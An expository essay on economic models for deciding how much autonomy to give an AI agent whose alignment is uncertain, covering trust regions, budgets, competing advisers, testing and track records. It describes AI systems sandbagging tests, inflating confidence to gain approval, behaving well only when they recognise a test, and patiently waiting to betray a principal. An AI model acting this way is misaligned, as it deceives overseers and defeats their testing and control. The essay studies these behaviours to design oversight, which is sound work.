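They find that she should set a *trust region*, a range of reported beliefs that she takes at face value. If the adviser reports something more extreme, she acts as if it had reported the nearest belief inside the region, where "nearest" depends on how much different mistakes would harm her. This limits what a misaligned adviser can achieve with a confident lie.

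For a statement that is either true or false, the trust region is a range of probabilities. The table shows how wide that range should be if the statement is equally likely to be true or false, honest reports would be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and her loss is the squared error of her estimate. The figures come from solving Dworczak and Smolin's equations for this case.

| Probability that the adviser is aligned | Reports she takes at face value |
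|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 |

Small doubts about whether an adviser is aligned considerably reduce the value of its most confident advice. Even when the person it advises is 90% sure that it is aligned, she should treat a report of near certainty as a probability of 76%.

Advice can be useful at much lower levels of trust when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose a program has a fault in one of ten modules, all equally likely, and the adviser knows which. If the adviser is aligned with a probability of 0.2, the module it names is faulty at least 20% of the time, even if a misaligned adviser never names the right one. A guess would be right 10% of the time. Dworczak and Smolin show that with N possibilities, the probability of alignment above which advice is sure to have any value always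 lies between 1/N and 1/2. For a yes-or-no decision, a decision-maker with no information of her own can't rely on gaining anything unless that probability is above one half.

In 2003, the economists John Morgan and Phillip Stocken studied a milder kind of uncertainty, in which investors don't know whether a stock analyst shares their interests or wants to push share prices up. This doubt prevents even an unbiased analyst from being fully honest. Such an analyst can credibly report only bad news, which a biased analyst would have no reason to invent. Investors should therefore discount only good news. Dworczak and Smolin's principal has to discount extreme reports in both directions, because she doesn't know which way a misaligned adviser would push her.

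### Rules that work whatever the bias is

In the models so far, the principal needs at least a probability distribution for the agent's bias, or a probability that the agent is aligned. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel 2014) shows that she can sometimes do without either if she delegates many decisions together. Frankel looks for rules that make her worst result, across all the agents she might have, as good as possible.

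Suppose the agent has an unknown but constant bias b and is in charge of N repairs. It sees how much each repair needs, θ, before spending anything, and it must spend exactly N/2 in total, which is the expected total need. The agent would like to overspend by b on every repair, but the fixed total prevents that, and because b is the same for each, it has no reason to favor one repair over another. It therefore spends θ plus the same adjustment on each repair, chosen to meet the total, and b has no effect on what it spends.

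The principal now loses only when the repairs need more or less than usual in total. If the needs of the N repairs are independent, her loss per repair is 1/(12N), leaving aside the rare cases in which the adjustment would make an amount negative. With one repair that is 0.083, the same as if she ignored the agent. With ten it is 0.0083, slightly less than she would lose under the best cap if she knew the bias was 0.1. She gets this result whether the agent's bias is 0.01 or 10.

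The budget fails if the agent's bias takes a different form. Frankel gives the example of a school that fixes a class's average grade. The fixed average works for a teacher who is too generous or too strict, but one who dislikes distinguishing between students could meet it by giving everyone a B. If the school knows only that the teacher wants better students to get higher grades, the best rule is a strict curve, where the teacher ranks the students and the school fixes how many receive each grade.

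A curve protects against more kinds of bias than a budget, but it leaves the agent less freedom to use what it knows. In the repair example, the agent would rank the repairs and the principal would assign an amount to each rank. Her loss would be 1/(6(N + 1)) per repair, or 0.015 with ten repairs, nearly twice the loss under a budget.

These rules also require her to know what the repairs need on average. If the true average is 0.6 and she plans for 0.5, the agent has to underfund every repair by a further 0.1. This adds 0.01 to her loss per repair, which more than doubles it with ten repairs. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) give a bound on the errors that quotas cause when the designer assumes the wrong distribution. The needs must also be at least partly independent of each other. If a storm damages everything at once, a fixed total will be too small, however many repairs it covers.

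Frankel's results are a problem for the strong version of the proportionality claim. An agent with an enormous bias can deserve a lot of freedom to divide up a budget, because the fixed total prevents it from acting on its bias. But the agent must still partly agree with the principal. A hostile agent under a strict curve would rank the repairs in reverse, and with many repairs the principal would lose about 0.33 on each, four times as much as if she had ignored the agent. Likewise, the treatment quotas in *Friend or Foe* offer little protection because a hostile AI can fill them with the wrong patients.

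An AI system might be a good candidate for a budget, because a company can easily give it thousands of similar decisions. But the system has to weigh those decisions against each other. If it makes each one in a separate conversation with no shared information, it can't know which repairs should get more of the total.

### Bias in more than one direction

An agent's bias can change with the situation even when every decision is about a single quantity, and Alonso and Matouschek allow for this in their model. When a decision has several parts, the bias has a direction as well as a size, and the direction can matter more than the size.

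Suppose a company is deciding how much to spend on security and on marketing, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Two AI systems know what both departments need. System A wants to overspend on security by 0.3 but has no bias on marketing, while system B wants to overspend on marketing by 0.3 but has no bias on security. In the running example, an adviser with a bias of 0.3 can't say anything useful. Here the company can ask A only about marketing and B only about security, and neither has any reason to lie.

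In 2002, Marco Battaglini showed that this works much more generally. Two advisers with different biases can reveal everything they know, however large those biases are, unless the biases lie along the same line. The principal lets each adviser's report move her decision only at right angles to that adviser's bias. Suppose A wants to overspend by the same amount on both departments. Its report should then affect only how a fixed total is divided between them, because A has no bias about the division. The argument works only if both advisers know the situation perfectly, each expects the other to be honest, and they don't collude.

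Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin pointed out in 2007 that a principal with only one adviser may be unable to trust it even on matters where it has no bias, if those matters are related to ones where it does. Suppose that whenever marketing needs 1 more, security needs 0.5 more on average. A company told that marketing needs more will then spend more on security as well. An adviser that wants higher security spending therefore has a reason to exaggerate marketing's needs, even though it doesn't care about marketing itself.

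If the adviser sees only what marketing needs, a bias of B on security makes it behave as if it had a bias of 0.4B on marketing. When B reaches 0.625, this effective bias reaches 0.25, the point at which useful advice becomes impossible in the running example. A large enough conflict over one matter can therefore prevent honest communication about another on which both sides agree.

The company can solve the problem by fixing security spending in advance and delegating marketing spending to the system, which will then choose exactly what marketing needs. The company has to ignore what this choice reveals about security, which may be difficult when the information is useful. But this solution gives it a reason to delegate some tasks and withhold others, even when the system would be equally competent at all of them.

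### How much an AI system's bias depends on context

Several kinds of research suggest that an AI system's bias varies, although there is little direct evidence on how it varies from topic to topic. One example is *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* notes that it can lead a system to endorse a user's dangerous beliefs or plans. In the running example, a sycophantic system has a positive bias with a user who wants to spend too much and a negative bias with one who wants to spend too little. Its average bias over all users might be close to zero.

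The same work cites research in which models detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior. If models do this, the bias that evaluators measure could differ from the bias in deployment, even on the same task.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show how the political slant of advice can depend on who asks. In the model, better-informed users receive more informative and less slanted advice. The slant matters most for users whose political preferences and factual beliefs point in opposite directions. The paper also proposes measuring how far an AI system responds to the facts by varying a user's stated preferences and stated beliefs separately. The model's results are predictions, so they do not show that current systems behave this way.

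Some of the more concrete evidence comes from an experiment in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which was run for a different purpose. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rated how morally acceptable an action was in each of 1,000 scenarios, then rated them again under each of 100 rewordings of the instructions that kept the same intent. The ratings differed enough that a weighted combination of versions came much closer to the original ratings than any single version did. If rewording an instruction can change a model's moral judgments, its bias depends partly on the instructions, as Bergemann and colleagues also suggest. However, GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, and newer models may be more consistent.

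### Whether systems can still be ranked

If one system is closer to the principal than another in every context, and errs in the same direction as the other, it is better aligned by any reasonable measure. Xu's comparison of disagreement intervals applies the same idea to yes-or-no decisions. But many pairs of systems will not be comparable this way.

Suppose system A has a bias of 0.1 on coding tasks and 0.3 on financial ones, while system B has 0.2 on both. If the principal sets the best cap for each kind of task, A is better for her when coding makes up more than about 54% of the work, and otherwise B is better. Two companies could rank the same systems in opposite orders and both be right. A developer who publishes a single alignment score has to choose some mix of tasks, and the score can mislead customers whose mix is different.

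The principal also loses less if she can tell the contexts apart. Suppose half of A's tasks are coding and half are financial. If she knows which is which, she can set a cap of 0.9 for coding and 0.7 for finance, and she loses 0.0313 on average. If she can't tell, she has to treat A as an agent whose bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, and she loses 0.0332 with her best cap, 0.776. So variation between contexts has the same effect as uncertainty about b, except that she can remove it by sorting the tasks.

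If the principal only wants to know which systems should have higher caps within a single kind of task, she can rank them by their average squared bias. The weak version of the proportionality claim then still holds, with alignment measured by average squared bias instead of average bias. This ranking doesn't tell her which system to choose.

### Competition among biased systems

A principal who can't find a well-aligned system might do nearly as well with several badly aligned ones. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system wants patients to get good treatment but also favors its sponsor's drugs. If every company sponsors a system, the favoritism cancels out when the systems' goals are averaged, and the average is exactly what the doctor wants.

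More generally, they require some weighted average of the systems' goals to be close to the user's own. In the running example, a weighted average of agents behaves like a single agent with the weighted average of their biases. Two systems with biases of 0.3 and −0.3 therefore meet the condition perfectly. Systems with biases of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 don't, because no weighting brings the average below 0.1.

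Collina and colleagues prove several results under this condition, one of which has a simple proof. Suppose each provider commits to how its system will behave, and the doctor then uses only the system that serves her best. If that system is worse for her than a perfectly aligned one, any provider could win her over by committing to behave as an aligned system would. That change would benefit the doctor, so it would also benefit the providers on a weighted average. At least one provider would therefore gain by making it, so the original situation was not an equilibrium. If the weighted average of the systems' goals differs from the doctor's by at most ε, she does at most 2ε worse in equilibrium than she would with a perfectly aligned system.

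Their experiments suggest that the condition is easier to meet than alignment. With the 100 reworded versions of the ethics instructions, the best weighted combination had about half the squared error of the best single version. In a similar test against people's average movie ratings, a combination reduced the error by more than 70%. They also compared nine language models with individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys, and combinations of models again came closer than any one model. The weights matter, since a simple average of the movie raters did worse than the best single rater.

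These tests show that a good combination exists. Only competition would make the systems act on it, and the evidence on competition is limited to simulated markets with at most six systems. In most of these, adding a second system helped the user considerably. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes that providers reach equilibrium in a very complex game and that the user draws the right conclusions from everything she hears. They also show that a user who combines advice from several systems can still miss information she needs if each provider designs its system as if it were the only one.

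Competition also would not remove a bias that all the systems share. Companies that train models on similar data, or reward them for pleasing users, may well produce systems that err in the same direction. A provider that offered more honest advice would gain only if users noticed.

Bergemann and colleagues consider a more direct way to make agents compete, which is to make each agent's reward depend partly on what another agent does. If the designer knows how the agents' biases are related, she can get close to the best possible outcome without knowing the biases themselves. But she has to control the agents' rewards, which a developer can do during training but a customer who can only set permissions cannot.

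In Collina and colleagues' model, the user also makes every decision herself. Competition therefore gives her a reason to take advice from systems she wouldn't trust to act alone, but it does little to support giving any of them more autonomy.

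## When the agent can influence the test that sets its discretion

A principal who is unsure of an agent's bias will want to test the agent before deciding how much discretion to give it. But when discretion depends on the results, as in the policy version of the proportionality claim, the agent has a reason to shape them. Uncertainty about a fixed bias calls only for a lower cap on discretion, whereas an agent that can shape its own results can get the cap it wants.

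### Capability that an agent can hide

Bergemann and colleagues study this problem for tests of capability. They change the running example by giving each agent a highest action it can take, which they call its capability. The principal doesn't know an agent's capability, but she knows how bias varies with capability, so she could infer either from the other. She announces in advance which cap she will set for each test result.

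An agent can deliberately do badly on a test, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*, but it can't display an ability it lacks. If a lower result ever earned a looser cap, a more capable agent would produce the lower result to get it. The principal can therefore rely on the results only if the cap never tightens as demonstrated capability rises.

Two made-up systems illustrate how this restriction can hurt the principal. The weaker has a capability of 0.9 and a bias of 0.05, and the stronger has a capability of 1 and a bias of 0.4. A principal who knew which she had would give the weaker system a cap of 0.9, which is all it can use, and the stronger one a cap of 0.6. But the stronger system can get a cap of 0.9 by imitating the weaker one. This cuts its loss by about three quarters and raises the principal's loss from 0.075 to 0.102, which is more than the 0.083 she would lose by ignoring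 the system.

Her best option is to give both systems the same cap. If they are equally likely, that cap is about 0.715 by the formula for an uncertain bias.

| Principal's loss | With the weaker system | With the stronger system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows which system she has | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.039 |
| She sets caps of 0.9 and 0.6, and the stronger system hides its capability | 0.003 | 0.102 | 0.052 |
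| She sets one cap of 0.715 | 0.009 | 0.079 | 0.044 |

The well-aligned system has a small bias and nothing to hide, but it loses discretion because no result it could produce would distinguish it from a stronger system that is holding back.

Now suppose the biases are reversed, so the weaker system has a bias of 0.4 and the stronger one a bias of 0.05. The right caps are then 0.6 for the weaker system and 0.95 for the stronger one. The weaker system would like the looser cap but can't pass the test for it, and the stronger system has no reason to fail deliberately, so the principal can set both caps as if she knew which system she had.

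Bergemann and colleagues prove that both patterns hold across a range of capabilities. Testing gives the principal the same payoff as full knowledge if bias never rises with capability, but no more than she could get from one common cap if bias never falls with capability. In mixed cases, such as when systems of middling capability are the most biased, she gives some systems a common cap and relaxes it for the most capable ones, which can prove their capability.

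The value of a capability test depends on how bias changes as AI systems become more capable, which nobody has established. Testing works well if more capable systems tend to converge on human values, a possibility Bergemann and colleagues mention, but it doesn't help at all if bias grows with capability, as in the pessimistic scenarios where bias increases with the gap in knowledge.

Developers' policies may reward models for hiding their capabilities. Bergemann and colleagues quote safety frameworks from 2024 and 2025 in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promised stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. If those safeguards restrict what a model may do, a model that shows more dangerous capabilities faces tighter restrictions. Bergemann and colleagues also cite experiments in which frontier models strategically underperformed after researchers told them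 that a high score would lead to restrictions.

This means that a developer with such a policy can't take a low score at face value, and should value any technique that makes capabilities harder to conceal. The frameworks can still be justified, because a more capable system can do more harm with a given bias. The model leaves this out by using the same loss function for every system.

Alignment is easier to fake on a test than capability. A system that can't write a working program can't pretend that it can, but a badly aligned system may be able to behave well for as long as a test lasts. If every type of agent can imitate every other, the earlier result applies, and no menu of permitted sets does better than a single cap.

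### Paying an agent in autonomy for its confidence

A principal could instead ask the agent how likely it is to succeed at each task, and let it act alone when it is confident enough. For example, a user might approve any change that a coding agent says is more than 90% likely to be correct. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows that this arrangement undermines honest reporting if the agent is also rewarded for acting alone.

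Without that reward, honesty is easy to encourage. Suppose the developer penalizes the agent using the *Brier score*, the squared difference between its stated confidence and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An agent with a 50% chance of success minimizes its expected penalty by stating 0.5. Stating 0.7 would raise the expected penalty by 0.2², or 0.04.

Suppose the user approves any task with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, and the agent values approval. An agent whose true chance of success is 0.5 will say 0.7 if approval is worth more to it than the penalty of 0.04. In general, an agent whose true chance of success is p will exaggerate to reach a threshold r whenever approval is worth more than (r − p)², so it will misreport tasks just below the threshold first. This can happen even if the agent has no bias about the tasks themselves, because the reward for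 autonomy is enough to give it a reason to mislead.

The "trilemma" of the title is that an agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and also act without approval if some of the most useful actions fall below the user's standard. It can do any two of these. For instance, it might report its confidence accurately and act without approval by choosing a safer but less useful action.

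The user can still make the right decisions when the agent's reports are dishonest. Suppose she wants to approve tasks with a true chance of success of at least 0.7, and she knows that approval is worth 0.04 to the agent. Lovén and colleagues show that she should raise the threshold to 0.9. An agent with a true chance between 0.7 and 0.9 will then report 0.9 and get approval, while one with a lower chance would lose more by exaggerating than it would gain from approval. She approves exactly the tasks she wants to, though many of the reports are false. This stops working if approval is worth more than 0.09 to the agent, because the threshold would have to be above 1. She also has to know how much the agent values approval, and that value has to be the same for every task.

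She could check for exaggeration by comparing the agent's reports with its results, but small exaggerations take a long time to detect. With a standard statistical bound, about 600 results are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.1 with a 5% risk of error in either direction. An exaggeration half as large would take four times as many.

An agent can also pass a common type of audit without telling the user which tasks are riskier. Suppose half its tasks have a 95% chance of success and half have a 55% chance. If it reports 75% confidence every time, it will succeed on 75% of its tasks, so an auditor who compares stated confidence with average success will find it perfectly calibrated. If the threshold for approval is 70%, it will also get approval for every task, including the half that should have been refused.

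Lovén and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, with 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers. For each question, they generated up to 32 answers and selected the one with the highest score, which combined the Brier penalty with a bonus for clearing an approval threshold. They tested 540 configurations, varying the number of answers, the size of the bonus, the threshold and the random seed.

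With no bonus, selecting among 32 answers roughly halved the average Brier penalty compared with no selection. The largest bonus raised the penalty by 41% from its level with selection but no bonus. The average increase was 1.10 times the standard deviation of the changes across questions. The selected confidence levels also bunched just above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, about 66% of the answers to questions below the model's reliable ability had confidence levels between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with about 19% without selection.

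The study's largest effect size, 5.35, is much less informative about the effect of rewarding autonomy. It compares exaggeration on questions below and above the threshold of reliable ability, and Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation inflates it. More importantly, the difference was just as large when they selected answers at random, because the model was already overconfident on hard questions.

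All five of the study's hypotheses also held up on two other small models, Gemma 2 and Yi. But Lovén and colleagues disclose that they revised the statistical tests for two of the hypotheses after setting their original plan. Because the researchers themselves picked whichever answer scored best, the experiment shows what selection for autonomy favors. It doesn't show that a model would learn to exaggerate if developers trained it on the same score, or that much larger models would behave this way.

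Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to get the confidence report from a separate critic that gains nothing from approval. The critic has to know as much as the agent about the chance of success, and even small errors let through some tasks just below the threshold. The second is to fix in advance which tasks the agent may do alone, pass the rest to someone competent, and enforce that division. Both restore honest reports by giving up some of the agent's autonomy.

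### Track records

Anthropic's constitution names a track record as one possible basis for trust. Track records seem harder to manipulate than test scores, because a long history of good work is valuable in itself. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies relationships in which one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and only actions can show who is reliable. People in these relationships have an incentive to build a reputation by giving accurate information or doing useful work. An enemy can build the same reputation, and Sobel also describes when the enemy benefits from exploiting it.

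An example shows how this affects gradual increases in autonomy. Suppose the stakes of an agent's work are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 over the first five rounds, and stay at 16 after that. If the agent does good work, the principal gains that round's stake. If an enemy agent betrays her, she loses that round's stake, the enemy gains the same amount, and she dismisses it. The enemy values a gain in the next round at 90% of the same gain now.

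This enemy will wait as long as the stakes grow by more than about 11% a round, so the principal's policy of doubling them after every success gives it a reason to wait. It works well for four rounds, earning her 15, and betrays her in the fifth, when she loses 16. Until then its record is identical to that of a loyal agent, so she can't learn anything about its aims from the four successes, however closely she studies them.

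If the stakes rose by only 5% a round, the enemy would gain most by betraying her immediately. She would lose 1 and learn that the agent was an enemy. But a loyal agent would need 57 rounds to reach stakes of 16.

Starting with small stakes and raising them slowly enough can therefore be a good way to learn about an agent. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson models a long partnership in which each side is unsure whether the other can be trusted, and the partners decide together how the stakes change. In the most efficient equilibria, they generally start small and gradually raise the stakes, and trustworthy and untrustworthy types separate quickly. Two trustworthy partners can cooperate no matter how suspicious they are of each other at first. An earlier version of the model, in Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), suggests that this pattern can hold even when the partners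 may revise their plans as they go.

*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) finds the same pattern in a model of repeated advice, where the stakes increase over time when the potential conflict of interest is large. In that model, the person receiving the advice has private information about the conflict, so the result doesn't transfer directly to an AI adviser with hidden aims. Watson's partners also differ from a developer and an AI system, because either partner can betray the other and both influence the stakes.

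These models support extending autonomy in steps, but the speed of the steps has to depend on how patient a disloyal agent would be. Nobody knows how an AI system with its own aims would weigh later gains against immediate ones. If it valued them equally, it would wait through any increase in the stakes, however slow. Replacing systems frequently would help. If a developer has a 10% chance of retiring a system before each new round, each round of waiting reduces even a perfectly patient system's expected gain by 10%. But replacement helps less if the system expects its successor to share its aims.

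The cap also matters because it limits how much an enemy can gain by waiting and how much the principal can lose. In the running example, the last increases in the cap add little, so a principal who worries about a patient enemy has a further reason to set the cap below the level that would be best for an agent of known bias.

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the framework of Bergemann's group to long-term relationships, where the principal can reward good behavior with future permissions. Tian finds a rationale for handing over control in stages, but a principal might reasonably reduce a system's autonomy for a while even though she has learned nothing bad about it. This conflicts with the simple policy of expanding autonomy whenever trust increases.

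### Tests that the agent can't tell from real work

The enemy in the example knows when the stakes are high, and an agent usually has to know it is being tested in order to cheat. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) show how much a principal can gain when the agent can't tell whether it is being tested. Their principal can only test an AI system on simulated versions of a task and then decide whether to deploy it. She can't limit its actions or punish it.

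An aligned system aims to behave well on the real task, and a misaligned one aims to behave badly. If they can recognize a test, both types behave well in it, so the results don't distinguish them. But software can be copied and its memory reset, so the principal can run the system many times in situations that look identical, one of which may be real, without letting it remember the others. A misaligned system then has to behave well with the same probability in tests and in deployment. Its best strategy is to behave well some of the time, because it never achieves its aim if it always behaves well, and the principal never deploys it if it always behaves badly.

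Suppose a misaligned system gains 1 by behaving badly in deployment, loses 1 by behaving well there, and gets 0 if it is never deployed. The principal deploys a system only if it behaves well in every test. With one test, the misaligned system's best strategy is to behave well with probability 0.25, so it passes a quarter of the time. With three tests, it passes about 5% of the time, and with ten, about once in 2,700 attempts. An aligned system always passes. Chen and colleagues call this the *screening* effect.

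The tests can also improve how a misaligned system behaves once deployed. If the system would gain 9 instead of 1 from behaving badly, deployment is worthwhile for it even if it has to behave well up to 90% of the time. The principal can run many tests and set the passing standard at good behavior in slightly less than 90% of them. A misaligned system will meet this standard, and will behave equally well in deployment because it can't tell deployment from a test. If the principal gains 1 from good behavior and loses 1 from bad behavior, she gains almost 0.8 on average from deploying the system, even if she knows it is misaligned.

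This *disciplining* effect is a further problem for the strong version of the proportionality claim, since the design of the tests, rather than the system's aims, justifies deploying the misaligned system. But such a system is suitable only for tasks where occasional bad behavior is tolerable. If one bad action did 100 times as much harm as a good one did good, a misaligned system would have to behave well more than 99% of the time to be worth deploying.

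Disciplining also requires the principal to commit to her announced policy. Once she knew that a system behaved well 90% of the time, she would be tempted to deploy it regardless of its test results, and a system that expected this would have no reason to behave well. Without this commitment, she can still screen out misaligned systems but can't do better than that.

A system's memory of earlier tests matters even more when the principal can't commit to a testing plan. If she can commit, she can choose the number of tests at random so that a system that remembers them still can't tell whether the next task is real, and this works as well as testing a system that forgets. But if she can't commit and the number of tests has a finite maximum, a misaligned system that has passed the last possible test knows that the next task is real and will behave badly. A principal who foresees this won't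 want to deploy a system she suspects at that point, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier point. Chen and colleagues prove that testing in this case leaves her no better off than acting on her initial suspicions.

In practice, the method works only if she can simulate the task convincingly and judge the system's behavior in the simulation, and if the simulated actions have no real consequences that the system cares about. Checking a mathematical proof fits these conditions much better than managing a long business project. Chen and colleagues also note that if AI systems have welfare, running them repeatedly with altered memories may be unethical.

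### Whether current models recognize tests

Evidence suggests that current models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. Bergemann and colleagues cite 2025 research in which frontier models distinguished records of evaluations from records of real use much better than chance. They also summarize several system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. According to Anthropic's 2026 cards, a training version related to Claude Mythos 5 became more aware, as training went on, of what was grading it. Claude Opus 5 can distinguish evaluations from deployment when asked, but in more realistic tests it rarely states a belief that it is being tested.

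A model that recognizes a test may still behave the same way in it. Opus 5 rarely said explicitly that it suspected a test, which could mean either that it seldom suspects realistic tests or that it seldom mentions its suspicions. But developers can no longer assume that a model treats a test as real, and they need that assumption to read a good result in the usual way, as evidence of how the model behaves outside tests.

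Chen and colleagues show that screening can work even when a system has clues, including quite accurate ones, about whether a task is real. With enough tests, the principal can detect nearly every misaligned system, provided that every clue the system might see in deployment also appears in some fixed share of the tests. The method fails if a clue appears only in deployment.

However, the number of tests needed can rise sharply. Suppose that real tasks always look real to the earlier misaligned system that gains or loses 1, but only 1% of tests do. The system can then behave well whenever a task looks like a test, without giving up anything on real tasks. It will pass ten tests about 90% of the time, compared with almost never when it had no clues. It would still pass 100 tests 37% of the time, and reducing that to 0.2% would take about 1,000 tests.

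A developer who wants to base autonomy on test results therefore needs to know how often the system mistakes the tests for real work, as well as how it behaved in them. This will be easiest to find out for routine tasks, which the developer can copy from actual use. The rare, high-stakes opportunities that a patient enemy would wait for are likely to be much harder to simulate convincingly, so good results on routine tasks are weak grounds for the largest increases in autonomy.

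## When behaviour is learned and not in equilibrium

The misaligned systems in these models of testing reason without error about what the principal will do. Real AI systems learn their behaviour in training, and that behaviour may not be a best reply to any strategy the principal could choose.

Some parts of the proportionality claim depend more on the equilibrium assumption than others. The loss from full delegation is b² as long as the agent takes its favorite action. For 1 − b to be the best cap, the agent must also spend up to the cap when it would like to exceed it. The agent doesn't have to predict the principal in either case. Advice is different, because a message is useful only to the extent that the principal can interpret it correctly. Doubts about equilibrium therefore mostly affect the advice formula, and so the result that a principal does better to let a biased agent decide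 than to ask for its advice.

### What changes in the running example

Suppose b is 0.1 and the agent reports the amount it would like the principal to spend, θ + 0.1. In equilibrium, it would instead send one of two coarse messages.

| What happens | Loss from advice | Loss from full delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides play the best equilibrium | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| The agent reports θ + 0.1 and the principal subtracts 0.1 | 0 | 0.010 |
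| The agent reports θ + 0.1 and the principal believes it | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| The agent reports or spends θ + 0.1 plus a random error | 0.027 | 0.050 |

A principal who knows how much the agent exaggerates can subtract that amount from its advice and lose nothing, however large the bias. At b = 0.3, she would lose 0.054 if she instead delegated with the best cap. Her only reason to delegate would be to save time. If she misjudges the bias, her loss is the square of her error, so advice still beats full delegation as long as she subtracts more than zero and less than twice the true bias.

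This assumes that the agent is more honest in its reports than in its actions. If an agent that reports honestly would also spend honestly, its bias is effectively zero and delegation causes no loss either.

The last row describes an erratic agent whose error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The figures ignore the limits on spending at 0 and 1. The principal's loss from full delegation is now five times what the formula predicts. Advice suffers less, because the principal can discount an extreme report before she acts on it, whereas under delegation the agent has already spent the money. If the errors affected only the agent's reports, delegation would still be better. So to choose between advice and delegation, the principal has to know both how the agent reports and how it acts, and she can't infer either from b alone.

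### People reveal more than the theory predicts

Economists have tested the advice model on people for decades. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, a 2003 working paper that became a 2006 article, Cai and Wang paired students at the University of California, Los Angeles, as senders and receivers. The sender saw one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most if the action matched the number, while senders earned most if it exceeded the number by a fixed amount, the bias. Everyone knew the rules, and no two students played each other twice.

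The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 between number and message would mean complete honesty.

| Sender's bias | Correlation, predicted | Correlation, actual | Receiver's points, predicted | Receiver's points, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
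| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

Messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. But for every bias above 0.5, senders revealed more than they would have in equilibrium. Cai and Wang call this *overcommunication*.

The extra honesty didn't help the receivers. With a bias of 4, they earned 65.8 points, less than the 71.6 they would have earned by ignoring every message and choosing 5. The messages did contain useful information. Cai and Wang's counts of which numbers led to which messages imply that a receiver who chose the best action for each message would have averaged about 77.5 points. But the receivers trusted the messages too much. When the message was 9, the true number averaged 6.0, while receivers chose 6.6 on average.

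Groseclose (2021), in *Do humans rationally discount biased signals?*, re-examined these data to test whether receivers correct for the sender's bias. In equilibrium they do, so the sender can't shift decisions in his favor on average. An earlier account of the same work, *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game*, reports that decisions were biased in every version of the experiment. With a bias of 4, for example, the average action was about 5.6 instead of the 5 expected in equilibrium.

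Overly honest advice therefore improves on delegation only for a principal who has learned to interpret it, and receivers did not seem to learn this with practice. Cai and Wang found no clear trend toward equilibrium in a group that played 31 rounds with a bias of 4. About three quarters of the students followed a simple rule. Some senders told the truth and others named the action they wanted, while some receivers believed the message and others subtracted the bias.

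When Cai and Wang pooled both roles, average earnings at a bias of 4 were 51.4 points, close to the predicted 50.5, because the senders' gains and the receivers' losses nearly canceled out. A model can predict average payoffs well while being wrong about how people behave, which is a reason for caution when someone cites a system's scores as evidence that it plays "close to equilibrium".

Later experiments show the same main pattern. Minozzi and Woon (2025) summarize 25 years of them in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*. Senders reveal less as interests diverge, but there is little or no support for the prediction that they divide the possible states into intervals. They tend to exaggerate instead.

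Overcommunication may not last, however. In Minozzi and Woon (2016), *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two senders with private preferences sent messages to the same receiver. At first they also revealed more than predicted, but they exaggerated more over time and communication broke down.

### Algorithms that learn from rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn higher rewards. Developers train language models with far more elaborate forms of it, so simple versions can show whether rewards alone push an adviser toward equilibrium.

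Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulated the running example with one algorithm as the adviser and another as the principal. The adviser estimates the payoff from each message for each value of θ, and the principal estimates the payoff from each action after each message. Both usually pick the option with the highest estimate, and they experiment less and less over as many as 10 million rounds.

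The pair settled into equilibrium play, and the messages became less informative as the bias rose. At intermediate biases, the adviser revealed as much as in the most informative equilibrium or the next one down. It dropped to the second at biases where it barely preferred the first, so the principal loses little from the drop too. In the running example with b = 0.08, she loses 0.026 with three intervals, 0.027 with two, and 0.0064 with full delegation. If trained advisers behave like these algorithms, the original comparison still holds, and the principal should delegate.

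A small change in the set-up, letting only the adviser learn, gives a very different answer in Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), *The Algorithmic Advantage*. The principal always knows how the adviser currently uses its messages and chooses her best reply. Calvano and colleagues prove that if the bias is more than half the gap between neighboring values of θ, the adviser never settles on any equilibrium.

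In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the adviser's language changed in a cycle. The adviser used common messages for the highest values of θ. For each lower value, it learned to send the message for a slightly higher one, which made the principal spend more. Eventually, it almost never sent the lowest message on purpose, so the principal treated that message as uninformative and spent about half the budget in response. That response made the lowest message attractive to the adviser for middling values of θ, and the cycle began again.

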